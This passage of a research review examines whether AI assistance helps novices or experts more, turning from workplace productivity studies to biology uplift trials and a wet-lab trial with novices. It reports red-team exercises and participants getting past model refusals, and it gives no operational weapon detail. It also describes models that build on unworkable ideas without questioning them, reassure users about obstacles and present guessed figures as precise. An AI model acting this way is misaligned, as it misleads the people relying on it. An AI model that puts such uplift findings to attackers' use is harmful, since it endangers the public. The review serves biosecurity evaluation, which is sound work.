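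The evidence about choosing among suggestions comes mostly from Kenya. Both the Kenyan and the consulting study used GPT-4, so the model is unlikely to explain why AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers in Kenya but narrowed it among the consultants. But the studies also differed in their participants, country, measure of success and length. A better test would give everyone the same AI and randomly assign some people to get one recommendation and others to get twenty.

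The contrast between short programming exercises and real projects fits the idea that easy checking helps novices most, but real projects are also larger, more complex and more dependent on unwritten knowledge. Code that passes a test can also fall short of what a project requires. In early work with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Becker and colleagues found that agents could often write code whose main function worked, but they left out required documentation and tests.

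The gap between novices and experts narrowed partly because skilled people had little room to improve, especially in the call centre, where the AI was passing on the best agents' own methods. Skilled people gain more room to improve as AI gets better, and the two METR trials suggest that this has already happened for programmers. The other three features could change too. An agent that tests its own work and picks the best of several attempts takes over much of the checking and choosing that now favours skilled users.

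This explanation was fitted to a handful of results after the fact. Few experiments compare less and more skilled people using recent agents. METR's second experiment comes closest, but everyone in it was an experienced developer.

### Carrying the results over to hazardous work

Productivity studies are most relevant to hazardous tasks that resemble the work they tested, and fraud is probably the closest match. A scam message is short, persuasive and fairly generic, like the writing tasks that Noy and Zhang used, and a fraudster who sends thousands of messages loses little when most fail. We should expect AI to narrow the gap between good and bad writers of scam messages.

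Office studies mostly measure average output over many small, separate tasks, so their results don't carry over directly to long projects. In the call centre that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, agents resolved about 82% of chats before they had AI. That rate is workable for a support team because an unresolved chat doesn't affect the next one. But a person who had to complete ten independent steps in a row, with an 82% chance of success at each, would finish about 14% of the time. The AI assistant raised the resolution rate by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be random variation. An increase of that size would raise the chance of finishing all ten steps to about 16%. The assistant's main benefit was speed, which would help a long project chiefly by leaving time to try again.

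Ordinary workers also get help that a person working in secret would not. A support agent has a manager, and customers who complain if an answer is wrong. Open-source developers review one another's code. Someone planning an attack can't ask a colleague to check the plan, so they would rely more on their own judgement and the AI's. That could mislead them, because in the brand task AI made wrong recommendations more convincing to people who didn't already know the answer.

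The workers in these studies were also not complete beginners. The weakest support agents had been hired for the job, and the weakest consultants had got into a firm that accepts about 1% of applicants. We can therefore infer little from a 36% gain for the bottom fifth of an occupation about someone who has never done anything like the work. Such a person has more to learn from AI but lacks the basic competence that let the weakest employees use its suggestions. Call-centre agents with less than a month in the job gained even more than the average newcomer. This mildly supports the view that AI would narrow the gap between complete beginners and experts too, though these agents were still paid employees doing fairly routine work.

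Some differences would make office studies understate how much AI could help a determined attacker. Noy and Zhang's participants spent less than half an hour on a task, and most had never used ChatGPT before. An attacker could spend months learning to use AI well and returning to the same problem. In the call centre, agents followed the suggestions more often over time, and those who had used them most kept the largest gains when the software failed. Refusals would make the studies overstate the help, because developers train public models to refuse many dangerous requests, while the assistants in these studies weren't designed to refuse the work.

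Hacking resembles these jobs more than laboratory biology does, because much of it is programming and feedback is usually quick, although failed attempts can alert the defenders. For biology, the Kenyan trial is probably a better guide than the call centre study, because its participants, like people working in a lab, had to pick out the useful advice, act on it in the real world and wait to see whether it worked.

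## Biology trials done at a computer

In most trials of AI assistance in biology, participants answer questions or write plans at a computer, without doing any lab work, and are scored by specialists or against an answer key. AI should be most likely to help novices in these trials, because a chatbot can supply facts and explanations directly and participants don't have to apply them in a lab. The earliest trials, with models from 2023, found little or no benefit. Trials with models from 2025 found large gains for novices, but didn't also give AI to experts.

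### The first trials, with models from 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team study, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model to measure that help. RAND gave 12 teams of three people seven weeks to plan a fictional biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9 for how workable they were.

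Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a gap that could easily be due to chance. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. With four teams in the control group, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

RAND also ran three extra teams. Two knew little about biology or language models, and even with AI their plans came last and third from last out of 15. The third was skilled at getting round a model's refusals but had no background in biology or in planning operations, and its plan scored highest. Mouton and colleagues said this was mostly because the team read the published research closely, and that the model contributed little. The plan also skipped a formal review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and a similar cut would have put it behind the best of the ordinary teams. Mouton and colleagues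 concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had AI. But all three extra teams had AI, so we can't tell how much it helped them.

OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, is more useful here because it gave AI to people at two levels of training. It recruited 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each person did five research tasks, which took about three hours altogether. On a ten-point scale, AI raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students.

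Taken at face value, this result is amplifying, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, and the difference between the groups' gains is even less certain. The groups also used different versions of GPT-4, and only the biologists' research version answered dangerous questions without refusing. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with 1% of the biologists', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards.

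Other differences between the groups could have favoured either one. About half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the biologists did. The biologists asked more detailed questions, which fits the idea that experts are better at getting useful answers from a model, though OpenAI read only a small sample of conversations. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, and it declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups. On two of the five tasks, students with AI did about as well as biologists without it. The trial therefore gives weak evidence both that the more trained group gained more from AI and that AI could bring less trained people up to the level of biologists working without it.

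### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic ran a similar trial before it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

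The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, about two and a half times the control group's score. The margins of error were wide, at 13 points either way for both the control and Opus 4 groups. The control group's range overlaps with the Sonnet 4 group's but not with the Opus 4 group's. All the participants made mistakes that Anthropic classed as critical failures.

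Anthropic's risk analysis had treated a gain of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and a gain of five times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, as a significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so a fivefold gain was impossible, since even a perfect score would have been only four times as high. The Opus 4 result was just under 2.8 times. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the model giving serious help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and applied stronger safeguards.

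Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts this result with RAND's and points out that models had improved a lot in between. That probably explains much of the difference, but the trials also differed in other ways. RAND's teams used models with safeguards, and one of the two models refused many detailed questions. The teams also had seven weeks. One team said its model saved time but offered nothing beyond the published literature, and saving time would matter more to someone with a two-day deadline.

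The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large effect on written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) as a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The practical effect depends on the starting rate, since the same odds ratio would raise a 10% success rate to about 34% and a 50% rate to about 82%. Neither Anthropic's trial nor AISI's comparison had a group of experts using AI, so neither can show whether novices or experts benefit more.

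### Novices with several models and plenty of time

The most detailed evidence on novices comes from the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which the data company Scale AI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It used eight sets of tasks, six of written questions and two of coding problems. Participants with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025 and compare the models' answers. These models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

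The ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability between groups don't affect the comparison. But the comparison relies heavily on those ten people, and some of the study's participants had experience testing language models. The 47 people who could program usually did one coding task each, and the researchers randomly chose whether they had AI.

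The overall odds ratio was 4.16 in favour of novices with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. The largest gap was on a coding problem, where people with AI averaged 78% and people without it averaged 17%. Both groups scored zero on another problem in the same set.

One of the eight sets was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which several AI developers also use to test their models. Its questions cover practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment might have gone wrong, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if the person judges every statement correctly. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement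 question right about one time in 1,000. Novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it.

AI made no clear difference on the 13-hour task, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, so the control group didn't have to find it. The result suggests that AI adds less for a novice who already has the right document, which would make sense if AI helps mainly by supplying knowledge. But the evidence is limited, since it comes from a single task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result also fits poorly with Scale AI's claim, in its summary, that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks.

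The models' safeguards don't seem to have hindered participants much. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no sign in their written comments of having had trouble getting past the safeguards, although about a quarter mentioned a refusal. The researchers inferred this from the comments and didn't test it directly.

### The experts had no AI

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of four tests. The experts could use any resource except language models or colleagues, but they had at most 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 on the multiple-choice tests. The extra time can't be the main reason the novices did well, because novices without AI had just as long and did far worse. But the experts might have scored higher with 90 minutes.

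The experts had the advantage of answering questions in their own specialities, which makes the novices' lead more impressive. But it also means that the two groups didn't necessarily answer the same questions.

The experts had no AI, so the study can't show who gains more from it. But the table gives the scores the experts would have needed with AI to match the novices' gains on two of the tests. The second test, SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, has a similar format to the virology test.

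| | Virology test | Human pathogen test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Score experts would need for the same point gain | 44.8% | 61.9% |
| Score experts would need for the same ratio gain | 121% (impossible) | 123% (impossible) |

On these tests, novices were certain to have the larger ratio gain, because even a perfect score with AI would have multiplied the experts' scores by less. The question is open only for point gains. To match the novices' point gain, experts would have had to roughly double their scores, which is plausible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the Beam model's own scores, with no person involved, as 52% on the virology test and 61% on the human pathogen test.

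If novices and experts had all submitted Beam's answers to the virology test unchanged, both groups would have scored 52%. The novices would have gained 47 points and the experts 30. To gain as many points as the novices, the experts would have had to improve on the model's answers and score about 69%. Trials that give AI to trained people can test whether experts can add that much to a strong model, and developers ran some with PhD-level biologists in 2026.

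### When the model does better alone

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, and they often did better than the novices using AI. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 61% and 42%. On the human pathogen test, novices with AI did about as well as the average model.

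Results from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, are weak evidence that people and models working together do better than models alone. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on questions from the exam, and the best model scored 21.1%. But there were only 18 questions, each answered by one participant, so 27.8% is five correct answers. The researchers also stopped collecting data on the exam early because a few participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

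On several tests, then, a novice could have done better by pasting the question into a strong model and submitting its answer. Unlike in the medical study by Bean and colleagues, where people often left important information out of their questions, the researchers here supplied complete questions, so asking well took little skill. Participants could still lose marks by choosing a weaker model, rejecting a correct answer or picking the wrong one when models disagreed. Some 83% of those with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, much as the novice tutors in *AI Knows Best?* benefited from following advice that was usually right.

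Comparing the novices with the best model is a little unfair to them, because they didn't know in advance which model that would be. They sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and spread the rest over many other models. Still, the gap on the molecular biology test is large, which suggests that difficulty getting good answers from the models held the novices back. People who learned which model to use and when to trust it could probably get more from the same models than these participants did.

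Developers sometimes use a model's own score to estimate how well a novice with AI would do. Anthropic, for example, compared Claude's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with experts' answers, treating Claude's as a proxy for those of an "uplifted novice". Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such a proxy overstates how well untrained people with AI now do on written questions, although it may be a fair estimate for someone who simply trusts the model.

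Written tests may make it look easier for novices to get useful answers from AI than it would be in a real project, because the tests supply a complete question. In a real project, the person has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them, and an expert is more likely to manage that.

### A low starting point

The 4.16 figure is large partly because the novices started at only about 5%. A gain of 12 percentage points sounds much less alarming than a fourfold improvement, and even with AI the novices got more than four in five answers wrong.

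All-or-nothing marking also makes the ratio larger. Suppose every question on the virology test had five statements and people judged each one independently. The scores of 5.1% and 27.7% would then mean that novices judged about 55% of statements correctly without AI, only slightly better than guessing, and 77% with it. AI would have made them 1.4 times as accurate on each statement but 5.4 times as likely to get the whole question right.

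It makes sense to give no credit for a partly correct answer if one mistake would ruin the experiment, but the smaller ratio is a better guide if people can find and fix their mistakes. The improvement with AI doesn't depend on the marking. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and on all three tests where they did this, people with AI were closer to the right answer at every point they checked.

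### Answers and deeds

The more serious objection is that these trials measure what people write rather than what they can do. Walsh (2024) described the RAND and OpenAI studies as testing parts of a biological threat, such as planning or finding information. Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether AI developers' tests measure how much a model could help an amateur. Anthropic itself calls written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also depend on hands-on skill, materials and persistence.

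Trained virologists scored only about 22% on the virology test, yet they run working laboratories, where they can look things up over several days, ask a colleague, or repeat an experiment that failed. A score on this test is therefore not the chance of completing a step in real work. A novice who scores 28% with AI has become better at answering difficult questions about virology, which is one part of the job, but has not become a better virologist than a trained virologist who scores 22% without it.

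Novices also had trouble telling which of their answers were right. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were correct only about 45% of the time. The figure for the control group was about 35%, so AI improved people's judgement of their own answers somewhat. But a novice who felt certain in a laboratory would still be wrong more often than not, and might not find out until days later.

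Good written answers may also fail to translate into success in the laboratory. This seems to have happened in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where AI access made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. One explanation is that the novices lacked hands-on skill. Another is that the models gave them bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models' advice had often been wrong, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Jia, Bostock and Mak similarly argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on lab inexperience for protection. If wrong advice was much of the problem, higher scores on written tests should eventually lead to better laboratory results, but if missing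 hands-on skill was the main obstacle, novices could keep improving at the computer without becoming much more capable in the laboratory.

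## Developers' tests with trained biologists

In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write plans and protocols using its newest models, and asked specialists to rate the help they got. Trained users are a harder test than novices because the AI has to add to what they already know. The results are fairly good evidence of how well people with different training do with AI, but much weaker evidence of who gains more from it, because few of the tests had a group without AI.

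Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers, listed a trial only for Anthropic. It seems to cover only the models current at the time, since it leaves out OpenAI's 2024 trial with biologists and students.

### A protocol trial with PhD-level biologists

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote a complete protocol for a difficult but already published piece of virology. None had a background in weapons or biodefence. They had up to 16 hours over three days. Six people had only the internet, ten also had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, with no biologist involved.

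Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Biologists using Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group and averaged fewer critical failures than those using Opus 4.6. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many protocols would have no critical failures, assuming the 18 are equally likely and independent of each other.

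| | People or runs | Average critical failures | Checks passed | Protocols with none, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 63% | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 76% | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 | 78% | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result | | 1.8 | 90% | 15% |

The newer model cut the average number of critical failures by about a third, but because of the O-ring problem, a single critical failure is enough to make a protocol fail. Under these assumptions, even a group that reached Anthropic's benchmark would produce a workable protocol only about one time in seven. In the trial, nobody produced a workable protocol, and the best attempts had two critical failures. Anthropic adds that even with a perfect protocol, there would be a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

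On average, the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone. The five agent runs scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists who used the same model. If a novice could get the same protocol by starting the agent, novices and biologists with AI would do about equally well on this task. But Anthropic's staff set up the runs and gave the agent extra tools, and no novices took part. The best biologist had two critical failures and the best run had three, so some people did improve on the model. Specialists in this procedure might have improved on it more.

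These averages are not very reliable. In an earlier trial, ten biologists with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The earlier group may have done better because it had four days instead of three, or because its members were more able. Either way, averages for groups of this size can shift by a whole critical failure for reasons unrelated to the model's quality, so the improvement of 2.3 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview could easily be an over- or underestimate.

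### More help where the user knows least

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, red-team Mythos Preview. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert a meaningful amount of time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

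Several of these specialists concluded independently that the model "helps most where the user knows least". They valued its ability to pull together research from several disciplines in one session, which might otherwise have taken weeks. The model narrows the gap between one person's stronger and weaker subjects, since a virologist gets more help with a neighbouring subject than with virology. This fits the view that AI helps mainly by supplying missing knowledge. But all of these users were trained scientists, so their conclusions don't show that a complete novice would gain even more.

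One of the experts warned that the impression might arise partly because people struggle to recognise errors outside their own field. This is a serious problem for any test that relies on users' own ratings, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

AI could help less knowledgeable people more and still leave them with worse plans. Suppose a plan involves 20 technical decisions and the model gets 17 right. A generalist who would have got 8 right alone accepts all the model's suggestions and gets 17, a gain of 9. A specialist who would have got 15 right alone catches two of the model's three mistakes and gets 19, a gain of 4. But the generalist's plan still contains three mistakes they don't know about, while the specialist's contains one. If a single mistake is enough to ruin the plan, the specialist is much closer to one that works.

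The rating scale is also limited because it compares the model's advice with other sources of advice and doesn't measure how much the user improved. The same answer might save a specialist an afternoon and be something a novice would never have found. Anthropic also measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. This is a sensible way to track how much AI has changed since then, but it produces larger gains than a comparison with the chatbots people already have.

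### Experts' plans and PhD-level plans

In another trial with Mythos Preview, ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological attack. Outside experts graded the plans and found none that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. By contrast, the specialists in the red-teaming exercise consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that the model is a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities".

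The comparison suggests that experts gained more, but it can't establish this. Anthropic assumes that experts could find a credible route to serious harm without the model, so their plans might have been nearly as good without it. The specialists also rated their own plans, perhaps too favourably, while independent graders assessed the PhD-level biologists' plans. The trial does show fairly clearly that a doctorate in biology plus this model was not enough to replace specialist knowledge.

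This seems to have been partly because the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning the premise, which graders found in some cases. Specialists are less likely to propose such ideas, so this weakness does more harm to people with less relevant training.

### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison between levels of training. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. With the firm Frontier Design Group, Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave them 16 hours to write a defensive research plan. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, the subject of the exercise, and the other three were general microbiologists. All five teams used Mythos 5.1, and the same independent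 graders scored every plan.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest innovation score of any team. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. Specialists were still modestly better at spotting fine technical points and steering the model towards alternatives. In one case, they noticed a trade-off that the model hadn't mentioned.

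This is the best evidence from a developer that AI narrows the gap between trained people and specialists, but it is not strong. No team worked without AI, so nobody measured how large the gap would have been without it. The generalists were microbiologists with doctorates, and they might have come close to the specialists with just 16 hours and the internet. Seven of nine participants said that the task would have been impossible without the model, but that is an opinion, and what it implies about the gap depends on which two disagreed. If both were specialists, for instance, it would suggest that the generalists depended more on the AI.

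Five teams are also too few to detect anything but an enormous difference. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten, too often to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. A test this small would therefore probably fail to tell the groups apart whether or not specialists have a real advantage.

Each team had someone whose job was to get good answers out of the model. This makes the comparison of biological knowledge cleaner, because differences in skill with AI matter less. One of the main reasons to expect experts to gain more is that they ask better questions, and this setup also removes that advantage. The results could be quite different for biologists working alone.

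### Who catches the model's mistakes

Other tests in the same system card suggest that subject knowledge still matters for asking questions and checking answers. Anthropic gave a group of its STEM Fellows, who have scientific training, a hypothetical weapons-design task with instructions similar to those it gave the experts. The model contributed a lot to the design, and the fellows found that it challenged weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. But they also found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers. Reviewers rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible, while the experts rated most of their own plans largely feasible.

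Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans. Reviewers found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and precise-looking figures that were guesses. The model tended to start with an optimistic plan and reassure the user about practical obstacles, but it readily revised the plan when someone objected.

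That last habit gives experts a particular advantage. The model could often improve on its first answer, but the user had to know that the answer needed questioning. An untrained user might get some of the benefit by routinely asking the model to criticise its own work, but they would still have to decide which criticisms mattered, and a model that gives in easily when challenged might also abandon a correct answer. Anthropic's account doesn't show how much of the advantage a novice could recover this way.

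The observation supports the argument that AI amplifies expertise more directly than anything in the biology trials discussed so far, but it is a summary of reviewers' impressions. Anthropic doesn't report how many errors the experts and the less specialised users each caught, and the two groups were producing different plans, so they may not have faced the same errors. The company also notes that some of the problems may be worse in the version the testers used, which had no safeguards.

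Mythos 5.1 had these weaknesses despite its strong factual knowledge. It scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test, which was more than twice the experts' average. People with relevant expertise could still find faults in its open-ended work, which suggests that experts may still have something to add even when a model outscores them on written questions.

### Results from later models

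Newer models have improved at this kind of work, though not always by much. In June 2026 Anthropic said its assessment of Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Biology experts who tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no better than Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5 was released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as only modestly different, with several of the same weaknesses.

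The latest results concern Mythos 5.2, from November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of two exercises with 16 participants each. A team of specialists submitted the highest-rated report, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but poor at judging how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

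We would expect a specialist team to place first with or without AI, so this result is weak evidence about who gained more. The low feasibility scores also suggest a floor effect, which makes the comparison even harder.

The time savings were much larger. Graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. The exercises lasted 16 hours, or about two working days, so if the estimate is right, Mythos 5.2 made the work roughly seven times faster. In each exercise, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But nobody timed a group working without AI to check these estimates.

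If savings this large are real, they probably help trained people most, who are better at recognising a bad plan and could use the extra 13 days to try again.

### How far to trust the developer's own tests

All of these groups were tiny, and much of the grading depended on individual opinion. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, the lowest possible score. They may have asked about different things or had different standards, and three people are too few to show which rating was typical.

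Anthropic also had a stake in the results. It designed or commissioned the tests, set most of the benchmarks and decided what the findings meant for its own products. A finding that a model can replace rare experts could oblige the company to take costly precautions or delay a release. But it published results that reflect poorly on its models' safety, and it applied expanded biological safeguards to Mythos 5.1 despite concluding that the model was below the threshold for replacing such experts. The company's stake is a reason to want outside checks, but it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

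Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to be able to replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. But they objected that Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, and that such tests take so long that they could become impractical as models improve faster.

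The reviewers also suspected that the model's score on one automated test, of designing biological sequences, understated its ability. Anthropic compared that score with those of people who had spent up to three hours on the task, but limited the model to computation that the reviewers valued at about $50. They estimated that the people had between two and ten times more resources. If the reviewers are right, the model may be closer to expert performance on that task than its score indicates.

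The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside testers access for other kinds of risk. Frontier Design Group did help run the defensive exercise, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names the firm among that model's outside evaluators, but helping to run one exercise is not the same as checking Anthropic's overall conclusion against the unpublished data. The reviewers had only the published results, so they could agree with Anthropic's reasoning but added no new measurements. They also assessed whether the model could replace top specialists, and a model that falls well short of that could still help generalists a great deal.

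## Laboratory trials with novices

In two published trials, people with almost no laboratory experience attempted biology lab work, half of them with AI. Neither trial found that AI clearly helped with a whole procedure, though the larger one found signs that it helped modestly with single tasks. Biosecurity researchers disagree about whether lack of manual skill or bad advice held the participants back.

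### Eight weeks without a teacher

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the larger trial, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, or about four weeks of full-time work. The 76 in the control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but couldn't post questions or message anyone. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters turned off.

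The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA, a type of genetic material. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

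Hong and colleagues published their main measure of success in advance, and the scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to match what their own staff could achieve, but they did this before finding out which participants had used AI.

### Better on most tasks, but not on the whole sequence

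| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

On the core sequence, the two groups differed by one person (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

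The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. Leaving out people who dropped out weakens this evidence because it can upset the balance that random assignment creates. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

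People with AI also learned more quickly how to grow cells. Half of them had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 in the control group, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Growing cells requires clean technique and the ability to judge whether the cells look healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. But the procedure is fairly standard, and participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for it from the models.

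The results for the core sequence suggest that a few able people did well on all three tasks. If success on one task had been unrelated to success on the others, about 1% of the control group and 2% of the AI group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher.

AI also seems to have left some people stuck on one task. In the control group, nine people produced the virus and five completed the whole core sequence. In the AI group, 14 produced the virus but only four completed the sequence. The other ten presumably failed at assembling DNA, since participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus. As the O-ring theory predicts, improving two tasks did little for the whole sequence while the third remained a bottleneck.

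### How large a benefit the trial can rule out

So few people finished that the trial gives little information about the ratio gain. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the control group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of finishing by three quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

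The trial puts a tighter limit on the gain in percentage points, because nearly everyone in both groups failed. The interval runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better, which rules out the gain of about 22 points that the researchers designed the trial to detect. It also rules out the 15 points expected by the experts and forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

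After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results from tasks that many people completed inform the estimates for tasks that few completed. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability.

Based on the model, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, was 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. If 12% of novices can complete a task without AI, about 17% could complete it with AI at the central estimate, and about 31% at the top of the interval.

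For the core sequence, the model's estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though fewer people in the AI group had completed it. The AI group's better results on most of the separate tasks raised the estimate.

The combined estimate is the best available summary of the trial, but it depends on treating the tasks as similar. That is questionable because the models gave useful instructions for growing cells but poor advice on assembling DNA. The estimate also reflects the models of mid-2025, so we shouldn't treat 2.62 as a lasting upper limit on what AI can do for novices.

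### How participants used the AI

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some used it heavily and others hardly at all. Growing cells was the only task for which the researchers tested whether heavier users did better. Their odds of success were somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the range of uncertainty included both no benefit and a large one. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of a failing experiment. Those who uploaded more images did no better.

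Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching a demonstration than by reading text. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less confident that AI was helping them, while the control group became more confident that it would have helped. The control group may have overestimated AI because they hadn't seen its mistakes.

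The researchers also looked at whether AI helped some novices more than others, again only for growing cells. Prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped. The estimated gains were larger for the least experienced, which would narrow the gap between novices, but the estimate was far too uncertain to rely on. People who scored higher on a reasoning test did better, by about as much with AI as without it, so AI doesn't seem to have made up for differences in general ability.

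### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

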